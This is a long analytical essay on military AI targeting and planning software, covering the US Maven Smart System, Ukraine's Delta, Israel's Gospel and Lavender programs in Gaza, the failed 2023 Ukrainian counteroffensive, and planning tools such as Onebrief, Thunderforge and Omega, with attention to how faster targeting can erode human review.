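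As with DART, the claim has grown with retelling. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched the earlier cell's performance. Army Times turned this into 20 soldiers managing "the same workload". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now write of 20 people doing work that had "required 2,000", and look for other military tasks where software could bring a similar gain. They date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The corps was a formal partner in the study and supplied data for it. This gave the researchers access they could not have had otherwise, but the evidence came largely from an organization with an interest in reporting success.

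The exercises do support the narrower conclusion that a small team with this software can move many targets through the paperwork from detection to an order to fire. This is useful because the paperwork was slow and prone to error. Testing the Maven Smart System against the older tools would show how much of the gain comes from the software, if the Army counted mistakes as well as targets.

Even a perfect match with 2003 would be weak evidence that the strikes did any good, as the failed attempts to kill Iraqi leaders that year showed.

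### Brose's argument for closing the kill chain

Christian Brose made the best-known modern case for speed in *The Kill Chain* (2020). He had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain. By the time the book appeared, he was in charge of strategy at Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous military systems and had worked on Project Maven.

Brose uses the term "kill chain" more broadly than US targeting doctrine. His version has three steps: understanding what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. He argues that the Pentagon focuses too much on buying impressive ships and aircraft, and too little on whether they help the whole force complete these steps faster than an enemy. Many of the Pentagon's systems cannot easily exchange data. The F-22 and F-35 fighters, for example, came from the same manufacturer but could not directly share basic information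 about targets.

This mattered less when the United States was fighting weaker enemies. But China has built large numbers of missiles that could hit American bases, ships and satellites, and Brose writes that US forces had lost nearly all their recent war games against it. A military that depends on a few expensive aircraft and ships would struggle if it lost some of them early. Brose wants a network of many cheaper machines that share what they detect, so that if one is destroyed, another can find the target or fire at it. Machines would collect and pass on most of the information, and people would concentrate on the decisions.

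Brose's argument does not require people to think less about each strike. If analysts spend 97 percent of their time collecting data, software could halve the total time and still give them many times longer to think. Apart from speed, software could also keep the kill chain working after an attack on part of the force.

Pentagon officials have made similar arguments from experience. In C4ISRNET's *Lack of access to data during Afghanistan exit* (2021), an official named Parker said after the evacuation that taking 12 to 14 days to assemble data might look good by the Pentagon's usual standards but would be an absolute failure in a future war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says staff used to move detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems", and calls it revolutionary that they can now do everything in one. In Maven Smart System documentation that CSIS obtained, Palantir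 promises commanders a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace".

Christopher Donahue, who took over the corps from Kurilla, described a wider purpose in DefenseScoop's *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon* (2023). He wanted supply, operations and intelligence data in one place "so a commander can make a decision". The same data could support decisions about the following month, but the exercises mostly tested strikes on targets the corps could see that day.

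Many of these people have something to gain. Anduril sells the kind of machines Brose recommends. According to CSIS, the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir made little money from the work at first but gained a stronger position inside the Pentagon, and Probasco found that some companies had worked on the system at a loss. Officers who championed the program have reputations tied to it. These interests don't make them wrong, and the Army and Air Force officers whom Beckett interviewed, who had nothing to sell, also complained of duplicated work and too few people to process intelligence.

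The argument for speed becomes weaker as it becomes more general. Cogbill has said that "Shortening kill chains is universally good", according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, but that cannot be right for every part of the chain. Cutting an hour of retyping is good, but it is bad to cut an hour in which a lawyer might have noticed that a building was a school, unless the target was about to escape and mattered enough to justify the risk. Brose's case also depends on having enough weapons to use against the targets, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that faster artillery will run out of ammunition sooner. Finally, a war game in which US forces lose to China because they are slow does not establish that they would win if they were faster.

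### The bottleneck moves to human review

A made-up example shows what happens when software speeds up only part of the work. Suppose it takes 12 hours to go from a first detection to a strike. Staff spend 8 of those hours finding, copying and combining data, and 3 reviewing the target. Delivering the weapon takes the remaining hour.

| Stage | Original cycle | Faster data handling | Faster handling and review |
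|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Human review | 3 hours | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Delivery | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 12 hours | 4.25 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Gain in speed | none | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Data handling in this example becomes 32 times faster, but the whole cycle becomes only 2.8 times faster. Even if handling took no time, the cycle would be at most three times faster, because review and delivery would still take four hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the improvement to the whole.

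Review made up a quarter of the original cycle. After the first improvement it makes up about 70 percent, although the reviewers are working as before. A commander who wants to go faster will now see them as the main obstacle. Cutting review to 15 minutes brings the total to an hour and a half, which is much more impressive than what the software achieved alone.

The pressure is greater when there are many targets. Suppose one team handles the data and another does the reviews, each working on one target at a time. In the original cycle, a target reaches the reviewers every 8 hours and each review takes 3 hours, so they have time to spare. With the new software, a target reaches them every 15 minutes, so 12 more are waiting by the time they finish the first review.

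The commander could add reviewers, and it would take 12 teams to keep up. That would use some of the staff the software had freed, which might be an excellent use of them. The commander could also send only the most important targets for review, or the reviewers could spend less time on each target.

A review can take less time without being less careful. Some of the 3 hours might be spent waiting for a document or repeating a check that another office has already done, like the duplicated reviews that slowed strikes on Islamic State. Software can help by showing reviewers the latest images, the no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm on one screen. But once the waiting and duplication are gone, any further reduction has to come from the time people spend examining the evidence and considering whether it might be wrong.

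CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is plausible for the first improvement in the table, but the second would need separate evidence. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson warns that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify its results, even though commanders still make the final decision.

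The corps could test this in its own exercises by mixing false targets with real ones and gradually increasing the pace. If reviewers kept rejecting the false targets at the same rate, the extra speed would have done little harm. If they began to approve them, the organizers would know roughly how many decisions an hour the staff could make before human review stopped working as a check.

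## 2022 to 2025: what Ukraine and Gaza are taken to show

In Ukraine and Gaza, armies used targeting software against real enemies, which was not possible in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Supporters of faster targeting point to Ukrainian gunners who can fire within minutes of a sighting, and to Israeli programs that helped produce more targets in a day than analysts once produced in a year. The same wars also provide evidence for longer-range planning, above all Ukraine's failed 2023 offensive.

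### How Ukraine's software links observers to guns and drones

Ukraine's targeting software originated in the fighting in the Donbas region, which began in 2014. Volunteers flew small drones to find targets for artillery, but each sighting reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls. The target had often gone by the time they could fire, as Yaroslav Honchar, one of the volunteers, recalls in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from the front.

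GIS Arta, which Army Technology dates to before the 2022 invasion, replaced those calls for some artillery units. It takes sightings from drones, phones and radar and sends requests for fire to the nearest available guns. According to New America's *How Ukraine's “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, a user touches a target on the screen and the program highlights the batteries within range. The program also takes into account which weapon suits the target, so a mortar might fire at soldiers in the open and a howitzer at a vehicle. Guns in several places can fire at the same target together, so Ukraine does not have to group them where one Russian barrage could hit them all.

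Kropyva runs on tablets and helps gun crews aim. New Geopolitics' *The Artillery* (2025) says Kropyva has drastically cut the time Ukrainian guns need to fire back at Russian artillery, but gives no figure.

Delta, which Honchar's group created, covers much more than artillery. It began as a digital map on which soldiers marked what they saw. Around late 2024, they were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Other programs feed the map, including Vezha, which collects live video from drones, and Avengers, an AI program that searches the video for vehicles and weapons. In September 2024, Ukraine's defense ministry reported that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That is more than all the tanks, armored vehicles, guns and rocket launchers that Ukraine counted in the Russian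 invasion force in June 2023, so many of the detections were probably trucks or repeat sightings.

*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) follows one target through the system, which Andreasen saw in use during an assignment with the US group that supports Ukraine. An operator has 30 live video feeds on the screen. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in a feed from another unit's drone. A person checks the picture, decides what the vehicle is and adds it to the shared map, where every authorized user can see it. The local commander has already delegated the authority to attack, so a crew within reach can strike without sending a request up through several headquarters.

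The Maven Smart System sends requests up the chain of command faster, whereas in Andreasen's example most of that chain is gone. The embassy staff in Baghdad had already shown with their "Planned Dynamic" procedure how much time a force can save by changing who approves a strike. Delta's gains probably depend on delegation too.

### How much time the software saves

The reported times cover different steps. New America reports that GIS Arta takes as little as 30 to 45 seconds from acquiring a target to assigning the fire mission. That figure excludes the time spent finding the target and the shell's flight time.

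The most dramatic figures for Delta date from November 2025. In Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool*, Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister, recalled that it might once have taken as much as 72 hours to detect a target and pass on the data for a strike. *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025) reports that Ukrainian forces now often spot and strike a target within two minutes. These figures compare a slow case before Delta with a fast one after it, so the typical time saving must be smaller.

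A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave Méheut and Konovalova a more useful comparison in August 2026. Gunners used to need 20 minutes or more to fire their first round after a unit reported an enemy position, and now need three to five. Both figures cover the same interval, but they are one officer's estimate. They apply only to artillery, although NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* repeated them the same day as times for drone strikes.

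### How Russia adapted

Russian gunners were also getting faster. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian officers who said that Russian return fire was very quick and accurate when it combined drones with radar that locates guns. When this worked, the whole cycle took about three minutes, compared with 30 in other cases. Little more time can be cut from a three-minute cycle, because a shell takes about 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometers.

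*Stormbreak*, Watling and Reynolds's study of the 2023 fighting, reports that Russia also spread its jamming equipment among many units instead of relying on a few large vehicles, moved to command software that works over any kind of connection, and fired fewer but more accurate shells because Ukraine was threatening its supply lines. Jamming also made two of Ukraine's best guided weapons, the Excalibur shell and the GMLRS rocket, less effective, and finding a target in seconds is of little use if the weapon then misses it. By August 2026, Russia was developing its own equivalent of Delta, according to an analyst who spoke to Méheut and Konovalova.

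### The 2023 counteroffensive

In June 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south, hoping to cut the land route between Russia and occupied Crimea. Ukrainian, US and British officers had prepared for months. The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (December 2023) reports that they held eight major tabletop war games. The games suggested that Ukrainian troops could at best reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023) reports that the troops had advanced about 20 kilometers after 100 days.

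The fullest public account of the planning is *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* (2024), by Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds. They worked with Ukraine's General Staff, used its figures and say that their analysis is not impartial, but they still severely criticize Ukraine's planners.

The original plan called for 12 brigades to break through on a 30-kilometer front and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. At that speed they would have had to defeat only six Russian regiments before reinforcements arrived. Watling and colleagues think this could have worked, but Ukraine never had the force it required. The outline was ready in September 2022, but Ukraine's allies did not pledge the main equipment until January. Many of the new troops had five weeks of basic training and perhaps a month of training together. Some brigades had to operate up to five types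 of armored vehicle.

When planners realized that these brigades could not carry out the plan, they hoped instead that the violence of the first attack would make the Russians run, as they had near Kharkiv in September 2022. But the Russians had collapsed there mainly because they had too few troops, and by June 2023 Russia had roughly doubled its force in Ukraine to 420,000. It also knew where the attack would come, partly from leaked US documents. The first assaults failed, and Russia could then use all 105,000 troops it had in the sector.

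Faster targeting could do little about some of these problems. Ukraine never had more than 55 of its 155 mm guns firing at once on the main line of attack. Each gun had at most about 70 rounds a day, and at times only 10. A crew can fire 10 rounds in a few minutes, so on the worst days software that found more targets would mainly have found ones the gunners didn't have the ammunition to hit. Better target data could still have helped them choose where to use those rounds.

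### Was foresight missing or ignored?

Some of what went wrong surprised the planners, and some of it did not. The table draws on the account by Watling and colleagues.

| Problem | What planners knew or assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Minefields | The war games identified them as a major problem | Ukraine started with too few mine-clearing vehicles, and some that arrived in August were not ready until October |
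| Russian helicopters | The war games identified them as a threat | Ukraine had no good means of countering them, and US approval to hit their airfields with longer-range missiles came in October |
| Training | The new brigades needed more time | They attacked anyway, since a delay would also have let Russia dig in further |
| Russian morale | Planners expected a collapse like the one near Kharkiv | Russian troops held and rotated fresh units into the line |

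The warnings about mines and helicopters reached people who could act on them. According to The Washington Post, Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, and Oleksandr Syrsky, who commanded Ukraine's ground forces, attended several of the simulations and heard the results. US intelligence agencies gave the offensive only a 50-50 chance. These leaders had already heard what a program predicting heavy losses in the minefields would have shown them, and Ukraine would still have needed vehicles that its allies had not sent.

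Misjudging Russian morale was a failure of foresight. Watling and colleagues could not establish why planners expected the Russians to break, and they conclude that staffs lack good ways of assessing an enemy's morale. Planning software could have simulated both a Russian collapse and a Russian stand, but it could not have estimated which was more likely without better evidence about the soldiers in the trenches.

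The best argument for planning software is the long lead times. Watling and colleagues estimate that preparing troops for this kind of attack takes about eight months. For an attack in June 2023, training had to begin around October 2022, three months before the main pledges of equipment. They add that Ukraine and its allies rarely planned so far ahead, especially at the political level. A tool that recalculated the plan every week could have shown ministers how many brigades would be ready in June and how many mine-clearing vehicles they would have. DART made similar calculations for ports and ships in 1990.

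That might have made delays harder to ignore. But the basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and the obstacles were partly political. The United States, for example, had recommended sending cluster shells in autumn 2022, but approval came late. Even a perfect forecast would have left Ukraine with a bad choice in June 2023, because waiting would also have helped Russia.

The Americans and Ukrainians also disagreed about the plan. The Pentagon wanted an attack in mid-April, concentrated in the south. Ukraine's leaders wanted more weapons and training first, and chose to attack in three places. Afterward each side blamed the other, according to the Post's second article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. American officers thought the Ukrainians had failed at basic tactics such as scouting the minefields. The Ukrainians thought the Americans did not understand how drones had changed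 the battlefield. Kyiv Post mostly blamed leaders who had made assumptions about what Ukraine's army could do. Software would have had to use one side's assumptions or the other's.

War games have done better over short periods. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) describe a four-day game held at Marine Corps University in the two weeks before the 2022 invasion. It covered only the first several days of a Russian attack. They found the real offensive "eerily similar" to the game, with a few stark differences, but they were judging their own game within a week of the invasion. The games for the counteroffensive had to cover events two or three months ahead and depended on brigades that were still forming.

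Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) drew a related lesson in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, which compares RAND's earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states with the real war. They stress that designers should explain their assumptions and why they matter. For the counteroffensive, the key assumption was that 12 well-equipped brigades would exist.

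The officers ran these war games as tabletop exercises, so the failure is weak evidence of how well AI planning software would perform. It does show that planning ahead can be very valuable, and that leaders can have a useful warning and still not act on it in time.

### Ukraine's drones in 2026

Since 2023 the evidence for faster targeting has become stronger, at least for an army on the defensive. Méheut and Konovalova describe a zone miles wide in which Ukrainian drones can spot and hit almost anything that moves, and report that Delta has helped slow Russian advances nearly to a standstill. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told them, "The faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win."

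Defenders seem to gain most from this kind of speed. Watling and colleagues found that drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) had helped defenders more than attackers in 2023. Attackers have to leave cover, move toward enemy jammers and bring supplies along a few cleared paths that the enemy can watch. If both sides can hit a moving vehicle within minutes, both will find it harder to advance. That greatly helps Ukraine in 2026, because its immediate aim is to stop Russia. It would help less if Ukraine again tried to retake large areas.

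Delta is also recording more activity. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026), which cites the defense ministry, troops entered more than 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. By October 1 the total included more than 3 million strike missions. The number of missions has probably grown much less than ninefold, because more units may now be recording what they do. They have a reason to, because the same module feeds a scheme that gives drone units points for verified kills, according to *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026).

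Those points could lead units to choose targets that score well over ones that matter more to the campaign, an old danger of working through a target list. But the records could also support planning. Delta keeps all its map data, so analysts could study which kinds of attack slowed a Russian advance a month later. CSIS noted around late 2024 that the developers had first focused on collecting data, and that their next big step was an AI platform to analyze it. By August 2026 they had built SPECTR, an AI assistant that answers commanders' questions, and commanders were soon to test it when planning attacks.

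Foreign armies are interested mainly in Delta's speed. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta connected every drone, sensor and weapon in one network and that the American system did not. In November, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Germany would adapt the software for its own forces. Germany will not have access to Ukraine's combat data, so it will have the system without much of the experience Ukraine has stored in it.

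### The Gospel, Lavender and the supply of targets in Gaza

Israel's air force had a different problem in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021, when it ran out of targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said analysts used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the May 2021 war, he said, a new targeting division using AI produced 100 a day, and the air force attacked half of them.

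A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that a group of 20 intelligence officers might have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel, one of the division's AI programs, could produce about 200 in 10 to 12 days. That implies a 50- to 120-fold increase, compared with more than 700-fold from Kohavi's figures. Kohavi was describing a division of hundreds of people as well as its software. Only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in the 2021 war came from the Gospel.

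The numbers were much higher after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. By early November the targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets, and in December the military said it had struck more than 22,000. It did not say how many of these the software had suggested.

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the reported types, which include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel reportedly hit to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Little is public about how the program chooses targets. A US institute's review of the 2021 war found one weakness in the program's training. Analysts had thrown away their records of places they had examined and rejected, so it had no examples of places that were not targets.

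Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses a method called positive unlabeled learning. Developers give the program data on people they believe are militants and on a much larger group whose status they don't know. The program looks for characteristics that the suspected militants share, then searches for them in everyone else. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

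A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, gives examples of characteristics useful to such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often. These might be reasonable clues in peacetime. After October 2023, most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, and many lost their phones or gave them to relatives, so once unusual behavior became common among civilians. One officer told +972 Magazine that the training data also included civil defense workers, which would make the program more likely to mark other civilians like them.

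### Twenty seconds for a review

The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A separate estimate of civilian harm followed.

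If the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. The share may have been higher at times, because the officers said they lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets. Confirming that someone was male would have caught few of these mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. In the book, the head of Unit 8200 had called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. If the officers' account is right, the army sped up approval by removing most of the check.

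Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered a place where they could be attacked, often the family home. +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the limit changed. They said that on several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. They also said the army usually used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive bombs.

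Israel disputes much of this. It denied having a list of people to kill and said that an analyst must examine every target independently. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a statement in which the military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. The military has described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources. This account is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists".

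The officers' accounts are also open to question because they are anonymous and differ on important points. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after the first week or two, but others said that approval to rely on Lavender came at about that time. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel had a tool that did what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not document when, where or how much the military used its programs. The strongest claims about review times therefore rest on a few people's testimony, although several of them gave similar descriptions.

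The scale of civilian harm is much clearer than the software's part in it. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks. According to UN figures quoted by +972 Magazine, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, which fits the officers' description of strikes on homes. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, from September 2024, cites more than 40,000 deaths. Nobody has published a count of deaths from strikes on targets suggested by the Gospel or Lavender.

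Software may also have made that harm harder to foresee. Israel used the locations of more than a million phones to estimate how many people remained in each of 620 parts of Gaza. Phone masts locate people only roughly, and many phones had no power, so a crowded building could look empty in these estimates. Human Rights Watch found related data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, including population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

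### Did more targets bring Israel closer to its aims?

Israel's government said it wanted to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, and to bring home the hostages taken on October 7. Having more targets to strike helped with part of the first aim. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior leaders and many of its fighters. But armed Hamas men reappeared on the streets as soon as the fighting stopped, and most of the surviving hostages came home through negotiated exchanges.

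The software helped Israel most with its least important targets. Intelligence officers could already study a few dozen senior commanders one by one. They needed automation because the army had decided to pursue tens of thousands of junior members as well. One officer called these "garbage targets", and another said the army later stopped attacking them to avoid wasting bombs. This is weak support for the case for speed, which assumes that the extra strikes are worth the weapons used and the lives lost.

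One reading of the Gaza war favors planning. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for an attack like that of October 7 more than a year in advance, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. An officer told +972 Magazine that nobody had thought about what to do in Gaza afterward, and another feared that bereaved families would supply Hamas with recruits for years. The two officers worked on targets and would not necessarily have known about plans made elsewhere. Still, their doubts concern the months and years after a strike, and supplying targets faster would not resolve them. Planning software might have helped a government that wanted to examine those doubts, but it could not have chosen who should govern Gaza.

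### Israel's prepared campaign against Iran in June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran on June 13, 2025, began very differently, with drones that Israeli agents had smuggled into the country and used against air defenses and missile launchers. Within hours, Israel had also killed several of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists. Officials described years of preparation. One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that analysts had been using AI since October 2024 to sort intelligence and help select targets.

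The opening strikes were fast because planners had already decided which people and sites mattered and in what order to hit them. AI had helped sort these targets over about eight months. This is evidence for the value of long preparation. It is weaker evidence for the value of AI that forecasts events, because spies supplied much of the information and people seem to have designed the campaign.

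The preparation also had limits. Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire 12 days later, and Israel relied on American bombers to strike the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again eight months later.

### Why one war cannot isolate the effect of software

In each of these wars, the software was one of several things that changed at about the same time. According to +972 Magazine, Israel began relying on Lavender in the same weeks that it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target and allowed more civilian deaths per strike. Any of these changes could have increased the bombing. In Ukraine, Delta spread while drones were becoming far more plentiful. The defense ministry's purchasing agency contracted for four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025. Russian advances might therefore have slowed a good deal even if the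 software had stayed the same.

Shortages can also hide the effect of software. A gun with 10 rounds a day looks much the same with a good targeting program as with a bad one, and a good plan fails if the brigades are not ready. How successful software looks also depends on how difficult the political aim is. Delta looks successful when Ukraine wants to hold its line, but would look worse if the aim were to reach the Sea of Azov. In Gaza, Israel wanted to destroy an organization that could keep recruiting, which would have been hard with any software.

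Ukraine may have the data for a better test of speed. Its units adopted Delta at different times, so researchers could compare brigades that used it early with similar ones still relying on radio calls, when both had about the same number of drones and shells. Better-led brigades probably adopted it first, and researchers would have to account for that. Planning is harder to test this way, because an army fights few campaigns and Ukraine cannot repeat the summer of 2023 with 12 fully trained brigades.

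## 2023 to early 2026: software for planning weeks and months ahead

Planners of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had to count on brigades, vehicles and ammunition that would not be ready for months. Between 2023 and early 2026, the US military tried several kinds of software meant to help staff plan that far ahead. Onebrief keeps all the documents in a plan consistent when something changes. Thunderforge lets planners query battle simulations in plain English. Omega, from Smack Technologies, learns to plan by fighting simulated battles.

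### Why a war plan takes two years

In November 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks reviewed the existing plan for invading Iraq. Planners had revised it in 1998, but it was still largely the 1991 plan, and updating it took about 16 more months. Hammond, Dean and Delts tell this story in *All According to Plan* (2025) to explain why the US military needs better planning software. They develop such software for the Army.

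Rumsfeld's overhaul led to the idea of a "living plan". Planners would regularly check its assumptions and data so that it never fell far out of date. More than 20 years later, Hammond and colleagues estimate that a major plan still takes 24 to 36 months to complete. Scale AI, which leads the work on Thunderforge, gives a figure of up to two years in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026).

The work is slow partly because a plan draws on so much information. Planners have to establish what the mission requires and test each course of action against what the enemy might do. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) lists data they need, including the condition of each unit, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and ports can handle, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts. Much of this sits in old computer systems that cannot exchange data, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting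 it before they can analyze it. The finished plan is usually a set of Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, and staff must then transfer its contents into the systems that direct the forces.

Scale AI points out that a military plan can miss developments that happen while staff are writing it, such as the spread of cheap attack drones in Ukraine. An enemy's first move can also make large parts of a plan irrelevant, just when staff have the least time to rewrite it. Hammond and colleagues report that crises now take up most of planning teams' time.

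Software can fix some of this without predicting anything, by gathering scattered data and updating what is out of date. Wrong assumptions about the enemy are much harder to fix, and a plan can contain them even when all its data is current.

### Onebrief: one change updates the whole plan

If planners learn that a port can unload only half as many ships as they had assumed, someone has to find and correct every copy of the old figure, which may appear in a briefing, a map, a timeline and several draft orders.

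Onebrief's *Built for the military* describes how its software avoids this. Planners store each piece of information once, in a "Card". Slides, maps, timelines and orders draw on the same Cards, so when someone edits the port's Card, the new figure appears everywhere. The program can also turn existing Word and PowerPoint files into Cards, and it logs changes so that users can see and undo them. Several headquarters can work on a plan at once. Onebrief also advertises a two-way link that keeps units and targets the same in the plan and in the Maven Smart System, which directs strikes.

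After correcting the port's capacity, planners still need to know whether the division that needs the port can arrive on time, and Onebrief has been adding tools for such questions. Its *Powering the Command Decision Cycle* describes software that flags conflicts, such as those between supply and troop movements, and a simulator that tests courses of action with the plan's own data. In January 2026 the company bought a simulation firm, according to Axios' *Onebrief, now valued at $2 billion, acquires Battle Road*. Onebrief also has an AI assistant that drafts and summarizes orders.

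Onebrief has no fixed planning horizon, because a Card can hold a task for tomorrow or next year. The users the company quotes include an officer who runs a headquarters' current operations and a long-range planner at one of the military's regional commands. The company says the software is "integral" to three of the four largest operational plans, so people do use it for long-range work.

Nearly all of its evidence, however, is about saving time. Onebrief's *400 People-Hours Saved* describes a user working on a war plan who no longer needed a two- or three-day conference of more than 20 people. The figure in the title is plausible, since 20 people working eight hours a day for two and a half days comes to 400 hours. The same user reported doing a month of work in a day. Onebrief also advertises work "3x as fast, at a minimum", but then says the average user finishes in half the time, which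 is only twice as fast. One customer reported a gain in quality, with information becoming 50 percent more accurate, but this concerns what the staff know about the present.

### Thunderforge: language models that run simulations

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. Scale AI leads the project, Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril contributes its Lattice software. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would direct a war with China or Russia. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the Pentagon wanted software to summarize large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, and run automated war games to compare the risks of courses of action.

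The war games are the most original part. The Pentagon already has hundreds of computer models of combat and supply, but Scale AI says most planners can't use them. Specialists have to set up each run, which can take days, and the output is hard to interpret. In a crisis, modeling is often the first step staffs skip. A Johns Hopkins laboratory has tackled the same problem with GenWar, which, according to Breaking Defense (2025), makes an existing high-fidelity simulation easier to use.

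In Thunderforge, a planner types a question in plain English, such as what would happen if the enemy closed a port in the second week. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, turns the question into settings for a simulation, which calculates how the plan would play out. One of the first simulations connected to the system is SAFE-SiM, which DARPA developed to model operations from the seafloor to space faster than real time. Other agents then read the results, write a report and answer the planner's questions about it. They can also change an assumption and run the simulation again without being asked. Scale AI wants them to run thousands of simulations overnight, so that by morning the staff would have a set of options and some idea of where each one fails.

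IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* adds that agents will criticize a plan from the viewpoints of different parts of the military. One agent might detect that a plan suitable for the navy leaves the air force without fuel.

This division of labor is sensible because the language model does not have to calculate fuel use or flight times itself. But it can still misinterpret the question or write a persuasive summary of a bad plan. Bryce Goodman, who leads the program, gave the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. That mistake is easy to catch on a map, but it is much harder to notice that a simulation shows the enemy defending a port it would abandon in a real war. Running the simulation 100,000 times will not help if every run uses the same wrong assumption. For the same reason, a plan that succeeds in 80 percent of simulated wars does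 not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of succeeding in a real one. Deep Green, DARPA's earlier attempt to simulate many possible futures, had the same problem.

Of the three products, Thunderforge is the most clearly intended for long-range planners. It is meant to be used first for developing campaigns, dividing resources across a whole region and assessing strategy, though its makers do not say how many weeks or months it covers. Scale AI says the aim is to help with steps that need judgment, and that existing language models can already speed up the paperwork. Yet in the same paper it calls speed to decision "a weapons system of its own". It also acknowledges that a plan that updates itself from live sensor data, which would come closest to Rumsfeld's idea, is "not yet a capability".

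### Omega: learning from simulated battles

Smack Technologies, which Andy Markoff founded with another former Marine Raider in 2024, considers general-purpose language models the wrong starting point. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Markoff argued that such models cannot work out which munitions must be where and when, or weigh competing goals. This objection is fair for a language model working alone, but weaker for a system like Thunderforge, in which the model passes the calculations to a simulator.

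Smack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulated battles, receives a score for each result, and gradually learns to prefer actions that score well. The program needs a great many battles to learn from, but Markoff notes that "There is no training set for World War Three", so the company has to make its own.

Markoff described how Smack creates training data for its software in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*. The company starts with one narrow problem from a contract, because simulating an entire world war would be impossible. Its staff interview people who have done the job and combine what they learn with the physics of aircraft, weapons and sensors. They generate a battle, and experts watch it frame by frame, marking anything that "would never happen". Once the experts are satisfied, the company produces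 thousands of variations for the program to train on.

A commander uploads intelligence reports and planning documents to Omega and selects the units and boundaries. Military Times reports that the program then generates plans and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each. During the operation, the commander can revise the plan when the weather changes or supplies run low.

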